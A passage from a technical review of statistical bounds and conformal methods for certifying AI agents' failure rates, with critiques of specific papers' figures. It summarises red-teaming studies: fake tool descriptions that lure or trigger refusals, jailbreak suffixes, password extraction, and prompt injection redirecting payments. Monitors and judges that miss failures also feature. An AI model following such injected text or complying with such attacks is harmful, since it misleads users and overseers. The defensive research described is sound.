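where $r_i$ is the score of run i. The first step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. It also uses independence, which lets the average split into a product. The second step holds because every score lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

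$$R \le \hat R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 170 failures in 1,200 runs, the empirical risk is 14.2%. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 17.7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

The margin would still be 3.5 points if none of the 1,200 runs had failed. That is wider than necessary, because a sample with hardly any failures gives a much more precise estimate of the risk than one with many.

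### The empirical Bernstein bound

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that takes the spread of the scores into account. An older result, Bennett's inequality, gives a small margin when the variance of r is small, but the operator doesn't know the true variance. Maurer and Pontil replaced it with the sample variance V. They allowed half of δ for the chance that V is misleadingly low and half for the chance that the mean is, which leads to

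$$R \le \hat R_n + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

For 170 failures in 1,200 runs, V is 0.122. The two terms add 2.7 and 0.7 points, so the limit is 17.6%, hardly better than Hoeffding's. The bound is much tighter when failures are rare, because V is then close to zero and most of the margin comes from the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### The exact binomial bound

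If r can only be 0 or 1, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and no general inequality is necessary. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 finds the highest risk p at which a result as good as the observed one would still have probability δ. With k failures in n runs, the limit is the p that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

For k failures in n runs, a spreadsheet can calculate the upper limit on the failure rate as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 170 failures in 1,200 runs, the limit is 15.9%.

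| Method | 170 failures in 1,200 | 12 failures | No failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 17.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 17.6% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Exact binomial | 15.9% | 1.6% | 0.25% |

The exact method gives the lowest limit in every column, so there is little reason to use the other two for pass-or-fail scores. They are still useful when r can take values between pass and fail, such as severity weights.

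Repeated attempts at one task are not independent draws. If the 1,200 runs are 20 attempts at each of 60 tasks, the operator can treat each task's failure rate as a single score, which makes n = 60. Hoeffding's margin is then almost 16 percentage points instead of 3.5.

Choosing the agent with the best test result also weakens the guarantee, because that agent is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Maurer and Pontil give the standard correction, which divides δ by the number of agents compared. If the agent with 170 failures was the best of ten, its Hoeffding limit rises from 17.7% to 18.9%.

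### Zhang and Kang's coding experiment

Zhang and Kang applied the first two bounds to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took 1,200 programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP and counted a program as unsafe if it failed to compile, raised an exception or called a forbidden function, such as one that writes files. The empirical risk was 0.142, or 170 unsafe programs.

Their formulas are slightly more cautious than the ones above. The Hoeffding formula has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), as in a two-sided interval. The Bernstein formula, which they attribute to Maurer and Pontil, has ln(3/δ) in both terms and a final term of 3 ln(3/δ)/n. Both formulas still give valid limits, but the limits in their results table do not match the formulas.

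| Method | Printed limit | Their formula at n = 1,200 | Formulas above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.171 | 0.181 | 0.177 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.157 | 0.181 | 0.176 |
| Exact binomial | not tried | – | 0.159 |

The printed Hoeffding margin would require about 2,200 runs under its formula, and the printed Bernstein margin about 6,000 under its own, so no single sample size can explain the mismatch. An unusually low variance can't explain it either, because the failure rate determines the variance when every score is 0 or 1.

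The printed Bernstein limit of 0.157 is below the exact limit. An agent with a true risk of 15.7% would fail 170 times or fewer in nearly 8% of tests. A 95% limit allows at most 5%, so 0.157 is too low.

The coverage figures have problems too. Coverage is the share of repeated tests in which the limit is at or above the true risk. Zhang and Kang report 95.4% for Hoeffding and 94.9% for Bernstein, each from 20 resampled trials, but a share of 20 trials can only be a multiple of 5%. Hoeffding's method is also cautious, so a coverage of 95.4% would be surprisingly low. Even with the printed margin of 0.029, the limit should hold in about 99.8% of samples of this size.

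None of this affects the theorems, which are standard. But the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that the empirical Bernstein bound is about 45% tighter than Hoeffding's, since the two formulas give practically the same limit at this sample size and failure rate. The exact binomial bound would have produced a gain of that size, with a margin less than half of what their Hoeffding formula gives. (The table's conformal figure, 0.154, is a different kind of quantity, which the next section explains.)

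The error makes little practical difference here, since 15.7% and 15.9% would probably lead to the same decision. It would matter more to an operator who planned a test around the printed margins, because the real margins are much wider.

### Rare failures

With no failures in n runs, the exact equation reduces to $(1-p)^n = \delta$, and for δ = 0.05 the limit is about 3/n. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, an operator therefore needs about 30,000 runs with no failures. If a person takes two minutes to check each run, that is 1,000 hours of work. The empirical Bernstein bound would require about 86,000 clean runs, and Hoeffding's about 150 million.

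One failure raises the requirement from 30,000 runs to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. An agent safe enough to certify can therefore fail a test that requires 30,000 runs without a failure. If its true risk is 1 in 20,000, half of what the operator wants to certify, it has a 22% chance of passing. An agent with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Some failures matter even at much lower rates, because a popular system handles so many requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) similarly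 expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent once millions of people use a model.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Test prompts that produced no failure can still differ in risk. One may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad response and another a one-in-fifty chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce a bad response.

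For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behavior. They convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then assume that for high scores, the share S of prompts above a given score follows

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

fit this straight line to the ten points, and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed.

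If the line is right, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A deployment with 100,000 prompts should include about one that triggers the behavior at least 10% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have found no failures.

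Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

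In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which a single pass through the model can calculate. Estimating p for a tool-using agent would require running the agent many times on each request. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling with a chat model, using at least 100 responses per prompt. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's chance of failure would exceed 50%.

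A forecast of this kind comes with no δ, so it is not a certificate. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it depends on two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, which is false for several common distributions, including the normal. The other is that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will score highest in use. If one prompt in 5,000 is an attack of a type missing from the 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores come only from ordinary prompts, and the forecast may be far too low.

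Schwarzer and Niekum also found such errors with real prompts. They took chatbot users' messages that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that each model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models they tested. In one of the worse examples, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

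*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026) got more reliable forecasts with a related method. The study used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and split them at random into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every request must therefore have had paraphrases in both sets, so the experiment couldn't measure what happens when a whole type of request is missing from the test.

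Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to fine-tune the model so that a forecast from a small test set becomes accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password. The method needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. Without one, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model.

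*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate tiny probabilities directly. The method starts many responses and periodically shifts the sampling budget toward the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the failure, by copying them. Each copy carries only a share of the original's weight, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate. This could be difficult for agents, because copying a half-finished run also means copying its databases and websites.

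Estimates of very small probabilities are hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which would take too long to estimate by ordinary sampling, and proposes a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

Optimizing the prompt finds failures more quickly, but it doesn't show how often users would encounter them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tries both to find failures and to estimate their frequency, for responses that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. On 12 models, the estimated probabilities varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. An operator therefore needs to know what users will send to estimate the probability of a rare failure accurately.

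### A certificate for tool selection

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies the exact binomial bound to agents that choose tools from a public registry, where anyone can publish a tool with any description. Its system, LLMCert-T, tests a two-stage pipeline in which a search program shortlists 10 tools from a pool of about 300 and a language model picks one.

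In each trial, another language model writes five fake tools and adds them to the pool. If the agent still picks a suitable tool, the other model receives that choice as input and writes five new fakes that are more persuasive, for up to ten rounds. The trial counts as a success only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of five specifications and calculated a 95% upper limit on the probability of success.

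| Specification | What the fake tools do | Success rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor Selection | Look official but don't do the job | 20% |
| Top-N Saturation | Crowd the real tool out of the shortlist with near-copies | 20% |
| Privilege Escalation | Demand administrator rights | 65% |
| Abstention Trigger | Carry warnings that lead the agent to refuse | 73% |
| Intent Shifting | Do a related but different job | 75% |

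In one trial, a user wanted to book a meeting room. The generator invented a tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which had no working code, and described it as verified and enterprise-grade. The agent chose it in nine of ten rounds.

An upper limit on the success rate also gives a lower limit on the failure rate, so the first row means that, with 95% confidence, the agent fails at least 80% of such trials. A lower limit can justify rejecting an agent but never approving one. To certify safety, an operator would need an upper limit on the failure rate, which the same 1,000 trials could also provide.

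Yeon and colleagues compare these limits with the agent's 77% accuracy without fake tools. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 77% is for a single choice and not for ten in a row. If the agent had a 77% chance of choosing correctly in each round, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 7% of the time. But its mistakes are clearly not independent, since the limit fell only from 81% with no fake tools to 73% after ten rounds of Abstention Trigger. Most of the drop to 20% under Distractor Selection therefore seems to come from the fake tools. The limit for that specification was already 50% after one round, where the comparison is fair.

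Guaranteeing a suitable tool a place on the shortlist raised the limit for Distractor Selection only to 43%, so the model often chose the fake tool even when a suitable real one was listed. None of the five defenses raised the limit above 30%, and the highest limit was 24% when the generator was told which defense was in use.

These percentages do not predict results in ordinary use. The generator was instructed to beat the agent's last choice, and few publishers would revise a tool ten times for one user's request. The main tests also used small open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

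### Choosing between close options

Operators often want to know which of several options is best, and finding out can take far more runs than bounding the risk of one. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what to do when an agent fails partway through a task. The software can retry the step, have the agent verify its current result, or hand the task to a different agent.

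One certificate puts a Hoeffding margin around each option's success rate and selects the leading option only if its lead is more than twice the margin. In simulations where the best option led by 40 percentage points, the certificate identified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per option. When the lead was 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs.

Real recovery options typically differ by 5 to 10 percentage points. With three options of equal cost and δ = 0.05, Xu and colleagues' formula requires about 960 runs per option to certify the leading option as best when its observed lead is 10 points, and about 3,800 when it is 5 points. A sharper test than Hoeffding's would need fewer runs, but usually still hundreds for a 5-point difference. In a pilot with 12 failed tasks and 32 runs per option, they could not certify a best option for any task after correcting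 for multiple comparisons.

Repeating a small experiment can produce the same winner even when that option rarely succeeds. In one test of GPT-5.6 Luna, the two halves of the experiment agreed on the best option or options 85.4% of the time, but the chosen options succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. In every case of agreement, all three options had failed in both halves and tied at zero.

### When the judge is wrong

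All the bounds so far assume that the recorded scores are correct. When there are thousands of runs, an automatic judge usually assigns the scores, and sampling theory does not account for its mistakes.

Suppose an agent's true risk of failure is 5%, and its judge misses 30% of failures but raises no false alarms. The judge will then flag about 3.5% of runs, or about 350 in a test of 10,000, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of 3.8%. This limit is valid for how often the judge flags a run, but it is below the agent's true risk. With more runs, the limit looks more precise but moves further from the true risk, because it approaches 3.5%.

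Let q be the share of runs the judge flags, s the share of real failures it catches, and f the share of acceptable runs it flags by mistake. Then q = sR + f(1 − R), and therefore

$$R = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.035/0.7, or 5%. But the operator has to estimate s and f from human-labelled runs, and those estimates also have errors.

One way to get a valid limit is to have people label a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. Let $m_U$ be an upper limit on the failure rate among passed runs, and $q_U$ an upper limit on the share of runs the judge flags, each calculated with δ/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

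$$R \le q_U + (1-q_U)\,m_U.$$

This counts every flagged run as a failure, so false alarms can only make the limit too high. In the example, $q_U$ is 3.9%. If people label 1,000 passed runs and find 16 failures, which is about the expected number, then $m_U$ is 2.6% and the corrected limit is 6.4%.

The operator could also have ignored the judge and had people label 1,000 random runs from the whole test. If they found 50 failures, the exact limit would be 6.3%, so the 10,000 automatic labels added nothing. A better method takes the judge's failure rate and adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels on those 1,000 runs. This gives a limit of about 5.7% by the usual normal approximation, though without an exact guarantee.

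Whatever the formula, the sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because reviewing only flagged runs can reveal the judge's false alarms but not the failures it missed.

The kind of mistake being corrected also matters. Yeon and colleagues had people check 200 of their judge's verdicts, and 93% were right. Among 40 verdicts for Distractor Selection, the judge had wrongly recorded one success and one failure. They corrected for the false success, which lowered the upper limit on the success rate from 20% to 18%. But an upper limit can be too low when the judge records real successes as failures. Correcting for the false failure instead would raise the limit to about 23%. The agent would still do badly, but 20% is a less safe limit than their correction makes it appear.

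Human labels also contain errors. The two people who labelled those 200 outcomes disagreed on 13 (6.5%), and a third person decided those cases. When the risk is around 1 in 10,000, even a much lower rate of labelling errors could produce more false failures than real ones.

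## Conformal methods for deciding which outputs to release

An upper limit on an agent's failure rate helps an operator decide whether to use the agent, but it doesn't prevent failures. If 14.2% of runs fail and the operator can tolerate only 5%, the software has to hold some outputs back, for instance by passing them to a person. Conformal methods decide which outputs to hold back by using a collection of past runs with known outcomes, called a calibration set.

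### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, bounds the score of the next run rather than the average over all runs. Suppose a shop knows how much its refund agent overpaid in each of 200 past runs. It sorts the amounts and takes the 191st smallest, say $4. The next run will then overpay by at most $4 with at least 95% probability.

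This requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next run is then equally likely to take any place when all 201 runs are ranked by overpayment, so its chance of landing in the lowest 191 is 191/201, or just over 95%. With n past runs and an allowed miss rate of α, the limit is the kth lowest past score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

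The limit is informative only if the scores vary by degree. Zhang and Kang applied the method to yes-or-no failures, using 200 calibration runs. With α = 0.05, their limit is the smallest number t such that at least 95% of the calibration scores are no higher than t. If 14.2% of runs fail, about 28 of the 200 score 1 and the rest score 0, so t has to be 1 and the certificate means only that the next run will either succeed or fail.

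The paper's limits of 0.154 for the coding agent and 0.101 for a web-browsing agent that failed in 8.9% of runs therefore can't come from its formula. A quantile of the failure rates of batches of runs could fall between 0 and 1, but for 95% of batches to have a failure rate of 15.4% or less, each batch would need about 2,300 runs, nearly twice as many as the whole coding experiment had. The paper's conclusion that the conformal certificate is the tightest of the methods compared is unsupported.

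Some tasks with right and wrong answers allow a graded score. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, samples about ten answers to each question and ranks the different answers by how often they occur. The score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. If the 95% limit is 2, for at least 95% of questions either the two most common answers include an acceptable one or the software flags that it may not have sampled one.

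An agent that has to pay one refund can't use a set of two answers, so Mouzouni also estimates how often the most common answer is acceptable. The estimates range from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on exam questions to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on questions about common misconceptions. Mouzouni acknowledges that such an estimate is too high nearly half the time, and adds an exact binomial lower limit. For a single answer that is either right or wrong, conformal prediction therefore ends up using the ordinary binomial bound.

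### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to choosing a threshold. Suppose the software gives each output a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and releases only outputs that score at most λ. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if past run i was bad and the software would have released it at this threshold, and 0 otherwise. The operator picks the largest λ for which

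$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The numerator includes a 1 because the rule counts the next run as a released failure. With n = 200 and α = 0.05, the numerator can be at most 10.05, so the threshold may release at most 9 of the failures in the calibration set. Releasing 10 would give 11/201, or 5.5%.

The operator raises the threshold as far as possible without releasing a tenth failure. The next run can then be a released failure only if it is one of the ten least suspicious failures among all 201 runs. Each of the 201 runs is equally likely to be the next one, so the chance that the next run is a released failure is at most 10/201, or 4.98%.

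Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any loss that has a known maximum and never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. The guarantee holds for any score, even a random one, but with a random score the software has to withhold many more outputs.

### What a 5% target covers

The 5% here is a share of all requests, including those whose outputs are withheld. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests and releases 200 outputs. If 50 of the released outputs are bad, the agent has met the 5% target, but 25% of what it released was bad.

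A customer who gets an answer cares about the share of released outputs that are bad. This share is harder to control because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. For example, one threshold might release 100 outputs with 5 failures, and a stricter one 50 outputs with 4 failures, so the failure rate rises from 5% to 8%. The proof assumes that a stricter threshold never raises the risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the risk can exceed the target by almost any amount.

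One way to restore the guarantee is to replace each run's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but the operator may then have to withhold far more. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), applying the same repair to the average loss is less wasteful, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of very large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives a guarantee from stability, which roughly requires that adding or removing one run has little effect on the result.

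*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) again uses the bounds for a sample of runs. Starting with the strictest threshold, the software calculates an upper limit on the failure rate among released outputs. If the limit is below the target, it tries a slightly looser threshold; otherwise it stops. Because the order is fixed, it doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds.

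Kotte's guarantee also differs in how often it holds. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the average in conformal risk control runs over both the calibration data and the new case. Some operators will therefore get a threshold that is too loose. If many operators each used 200 calibration runs and a 5% target, about 45% of them would end up with a true risk above 5%, and one in 20 with a risk above 7.7%. (This assumes that the agent fails often enough for the threshold to matter.)

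An operator who wants 95% confidence in one particular threshold has to be stricter. With 200 runs, the exact binomial bound allows only 4 released failures instead of 9. For rare failures, if the threshold would release no failures among the calibration runs, conformal risk control can support a target of 1 in 10,000 with 9,999 runs, while a 95% certificate needs about 30,000.

### The abstention floor

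However good the score is, an agent that fails too often has to abstain on a minimum share of requests. Let μ be the base risk, the failure rate if the software released everything, and let p be the share of outputs it releases. If at most a fraction α of the released outputs may be bad, they contain at most αp failures per request. The withheld outputs contain at most 1 − p, since at worst they are all failures. So μ ≤ αp + 1 − p, which means that

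$$\text{share withheld}=1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For μ = 0.142 and α = 0.05, this is 0.092/0.95, or 9.7%. In the best case, out of 1,000 requests, the software would withhold 97 outputs, all of them failures, and release 903, 45 of them bad. Each good output it withholds by mistake raises the number it must withhold.

Kotte, whose June 2026 paper derives this floor, also tested how often a certificate is possible in practice. The tests covered six open-weight models on eight datasets for finding names in text, extracting data as JSON, answering factual questions and answering exam questions. There were 716 configurations, each a combination of model, dataset, suspicion score and target (from 5% to 20%), and the allowed error probability δ was 0.1.

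| Bound | Configurations certified |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) |

The betting method starts with one unit of imaginary money and uses each released calibration output to bet that the failure rate is below the target. Good outputs increase the money and bad ones reduce it. If the true rate is at or above the target, the money reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so reaching that amount is good evidence that the rate is below the target.

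Nearly all the certified configurations needed little help to meet their targets. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations whose losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. On the JSON task, the average base risk was 3.3%, so the software could usually meet the target without withholding any outputs. Over five random splits of the data, only one of the 409 configurations certified by the betting method exceeded its target on the test data.

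Kotte argues that the low numbers follow from the floor, since the base risk was above the target for most tasks. I think the floor explains only part of this, because it sets a minimum for abstention but doesn't rule out a certificate. On humanities exam questions, the average base risk was 33%, so a 10% target requires withholding at least 26% of the answers. Some operators would accept that, but almost no configuration of this kind received a certificate at 10%. The rest has to come from small samples and scores that are poor at separating bad answers from good ones.

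### How well the score ranks bad outputs

As with the classifiers for insecure code, AUC measures how well a suspicion score ranks bad outputs above good ones. The next table shows how much an operator would have to withhold at different AUCs. It assumes that 14.2% of outputs are bad before filtering, that the target is 5% among released outputs, that calibration data is unlimited, and that scores for good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

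| AUC | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (perfect) | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.6 | over 99% |

If the score can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones (AUC 0.5), 14.2% of released outputs are bad at any threshold, so the software can never release anything. The same score could keep bad releases to 5% of all requests if the software withheld a random 65% of outputs.

Most scores in Kotte's tests fall in the bottom half of this range. The figures below are average AUCs for four of the eight datasets.

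| Score | Names in news | Trivia | Science exams | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency: do ten samples agree? | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Token margin: how far ahead was the top token? | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Likelihood: how probable was the output to the model? | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Self-consistency was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. Semantic entropy did badly partly because the software grouped only identical answers, not all answers with the same meaning. Combining several scores raised the AUC by 0.004 on average, and it never produced a certificate when every individual score had failed to.

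### Choosing settings and deleting claims

Two systems from 2024 brought these methods to text generation. C-RAG, by Kang and colleagues, chooses settings for a retrieval-augmented model instead of judging individual outputs. It takes a calibration set of questions with reference answers, and a list of possible settings, such as the number of documents to retrieve and the number of answers to generate. It runs each setting on the calibration set and calculates an upper limit on its average loss. To meet a target, it tests every setting, dividing the allowed error probability δ among the tests, and keeps the settings that pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has an average risk below the target.

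Kang and colleagues tested C-RAG with Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets, using a loss based on overlap with the reference text. C-RAG's upper limits on the loss stayed above the losses they measured on random test sets, sometimes by as little as 0.001, and retrieving more documents lowered the limits. The weakest part is the loss itself, because when a setting produces several answers, it counts only the best one, which a user without the reference text couldn't identify. A separate proof that retrieval lowers the limit assumes a model with a single attention layer, which is far simpler than Llama-2-7b.

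*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) deletes doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest. GPT-4 splits each answer into claims, and each claim is scored by how often it appears in five other sampled answers. For each labelled calibration answer, the method finds the lowest score threshold at and above which all the remaining claims are true, then takes the conformal quantile of these thresholds. The quantile is informative because the thresholds vary by degree, unlike yes-or-no failures.

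For a new answer, the software deletes every claim that scores below the limit and merges the remaining claims into a shorter text. On average over calibration sets, the whole text is true with probability at least 1 − α. In one case, the software kept the profession and employer of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy in a biography by GPT-4, but deleted his date of birth and award nominations.

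Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three datasets. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 30% or less to 80%. For math problems, removing only 10% of the claims raised this share by about 15 percentage points. But with 25 answers for calibration, the share of answers with no false claim varied between random splits with a standard deviation of 9 points, so a single operator's result could fall well below the target.

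*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the quality of the result depends on how well the software scores claims and how many false claims the model makes. The guarantee also does not cover omissions, so an empty answer counts as true, and so does one that has lost a warning the user needed. Because the original method judges each claim separately, it can delete a step in a chain of reasoning and keep true steps that relied on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem.

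### Rewriting flagged claims

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, October 2026) replaces doubtful text instead of deleting it. The method needs a set of calibration prompts and a guardrail, a second model that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. Whenever the language model reaches the likely end of a claim, the guardrail scores the text so far. If the score is too high, the software goes back to the end of the previous claim and samples again. If resampling keeps failing, it adds random noise to the language model's internal state to produce more varied text.

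The software then calculates an upper limit on the average guardrail score that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Like C-RAG, it can also select settings that meet a target. In both papers, the inequalities behind the guarantee limit the average, although the papers write the guarantee as if it applied to each output.

The tests used two Llama models and two sets of harmful requests, with added strings of characters designed to make the models comply. Every setting certified for a target risk of 0.10 had a measured risk below that. The method had the lowest measured risk of the six compared. It took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 with stored intermediate results, while generating ten responses and picking the safest took more than 40.

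The certificate limits the guardrail's score, not harm. Harmful text that the guardrail misses counts as safe, and the method may favor such text because it keeps sampling until an output passes the guardrail. As with any automatic judge, an operator would have to check a sample of the outputs by hand to learn how often harmful text passes.

A further proof shows that, without the added noise, rewriting gives the same distribution as generating whole responses and discarding those the guardrail rejects. The proof assumes that a response is unsafe if any beginning of it is unsafe. A reply that repeats a dangerous myth to refute it can break this assumption, because the guardrail may reject the first sentence but accept the whole reply.

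### Whole trajectories

Text can be rewritten before anyone reads it, but an agent with tools may have done something wrong long before its final message. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, published in June, therefore treat the whole trajectory as one unit. Their method needs a risk score for each step while the agent runs, and labels for past runs that record whether each step failed. It combines the step scores $S_1, \dots, S_T$ into

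$$S = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-S_j),$$

so one very suspicious step or several mildly suspicious ones can give a high total. Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give 0.32. The software releases the result if S is below a threshold, which it sets with the rule for conformal risk control.

On average over calibration sets, at most a fraction α of requests end in a released failure. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable.

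Opoku and Banahene also prove that checking only final answers can miss failures. Let A be 1 if the software releases the result, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. The run as a whole fails if either V or U is 1, so

$$\Pr(\text{released failure})=\mathbb{E}[AV]+\mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U].$$

A check on final answers limits only the first term. The second term covers runs like the one where the refund agent paid Dana before verifying her identity, then ended with a good final message.

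If the operator labels whole trajectories, conformal risk control gives a valid limit on risk even with a score based only on the final answer. Scoring the earlier steps too lets the software withhold fewer good runs.

In the most realistic test, an agent that used no commercial language model answered questions by retrieving passages and sometimes calling a counting tool. The target was 8%, and the tasks became much harder partway through.

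| Method | Requests with a released failure | Requests withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Full ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% |

The full method adjusts for changing conditions. Without this adjustment, a fixed threshold on the trajectory score released failures in 22.9% of requests.

The 5.5% is a share of all requests. Since the full method released only 13.6% of the results, about 40% of the released ones came from failed runs. This share is high partly because retrieval failed in 91.4% of the harder tasks in the test, so at most 8.6% of the runs can have been good. The method released nearly all of these good runs. To keep failures to 8% of released results, any method would have had to withhold at least 91% of all results.

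The weakest assumption is that the step scores and labels capture the failures that matter. If they don't, Opoku and Banahene write, the method "will faithfully control the wrong quantity". The complete score is also available only after the run ends, when the agent may already have paid the refund. The method's alarm can stop a run early, but the theorem for it limits only false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch failures.

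### A separate budget for each kind of argument

An operator can also apply a threshold to a tool call before it runs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) proposes applying one to each argument of the call to guard against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Suppose an agent is paying an invoice, and hidden text in an email tells it to use a different account. The email may legitimately supply the amount, but it should never determine the account.

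A limit on the average over all arguments can hide such failures. About 12% of arguments in the data were targets, such as a recipient or an account. If all failures affect targets, an overall limit of 1% allows a failure rate of about 8% among targets. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, only 2.9% of all arguments were failures, yet the software let through every target that an attacker had changed.

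The method assigns each argument a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and scores how much more the argument resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's own request. People or programs label past arguments according to whether an attacker changed them. The method then applies conformal risk control separately to the arguments in each role. During a run, it restores a suspicious argument to a trusted value if one is available, and otherwise blocks the call or asks a person.

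This keeps each role's average failure rate below that role's target. A stricter version divides δ among the roles and uses the exact binomial bound for each, so all the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

Some roles are too rare to certify separately. Each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credentials, but certifying a 1% failure rate takes at least 99 examples under the simple rule and about 300 under the stricter one. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands. The certificate then applies only to the pool as a whole, so the failure rate for credentials alone could be higher.

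The evaluation replayed recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two prompt-injection benchmarks. With a 2% target, a score that an operator could use in practice kept failures among targets at 0.3% or less, but with a large tradeoff.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if suspicious calls are blocked | Tasks completed if values are restored |
|---|---|---|---|
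| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
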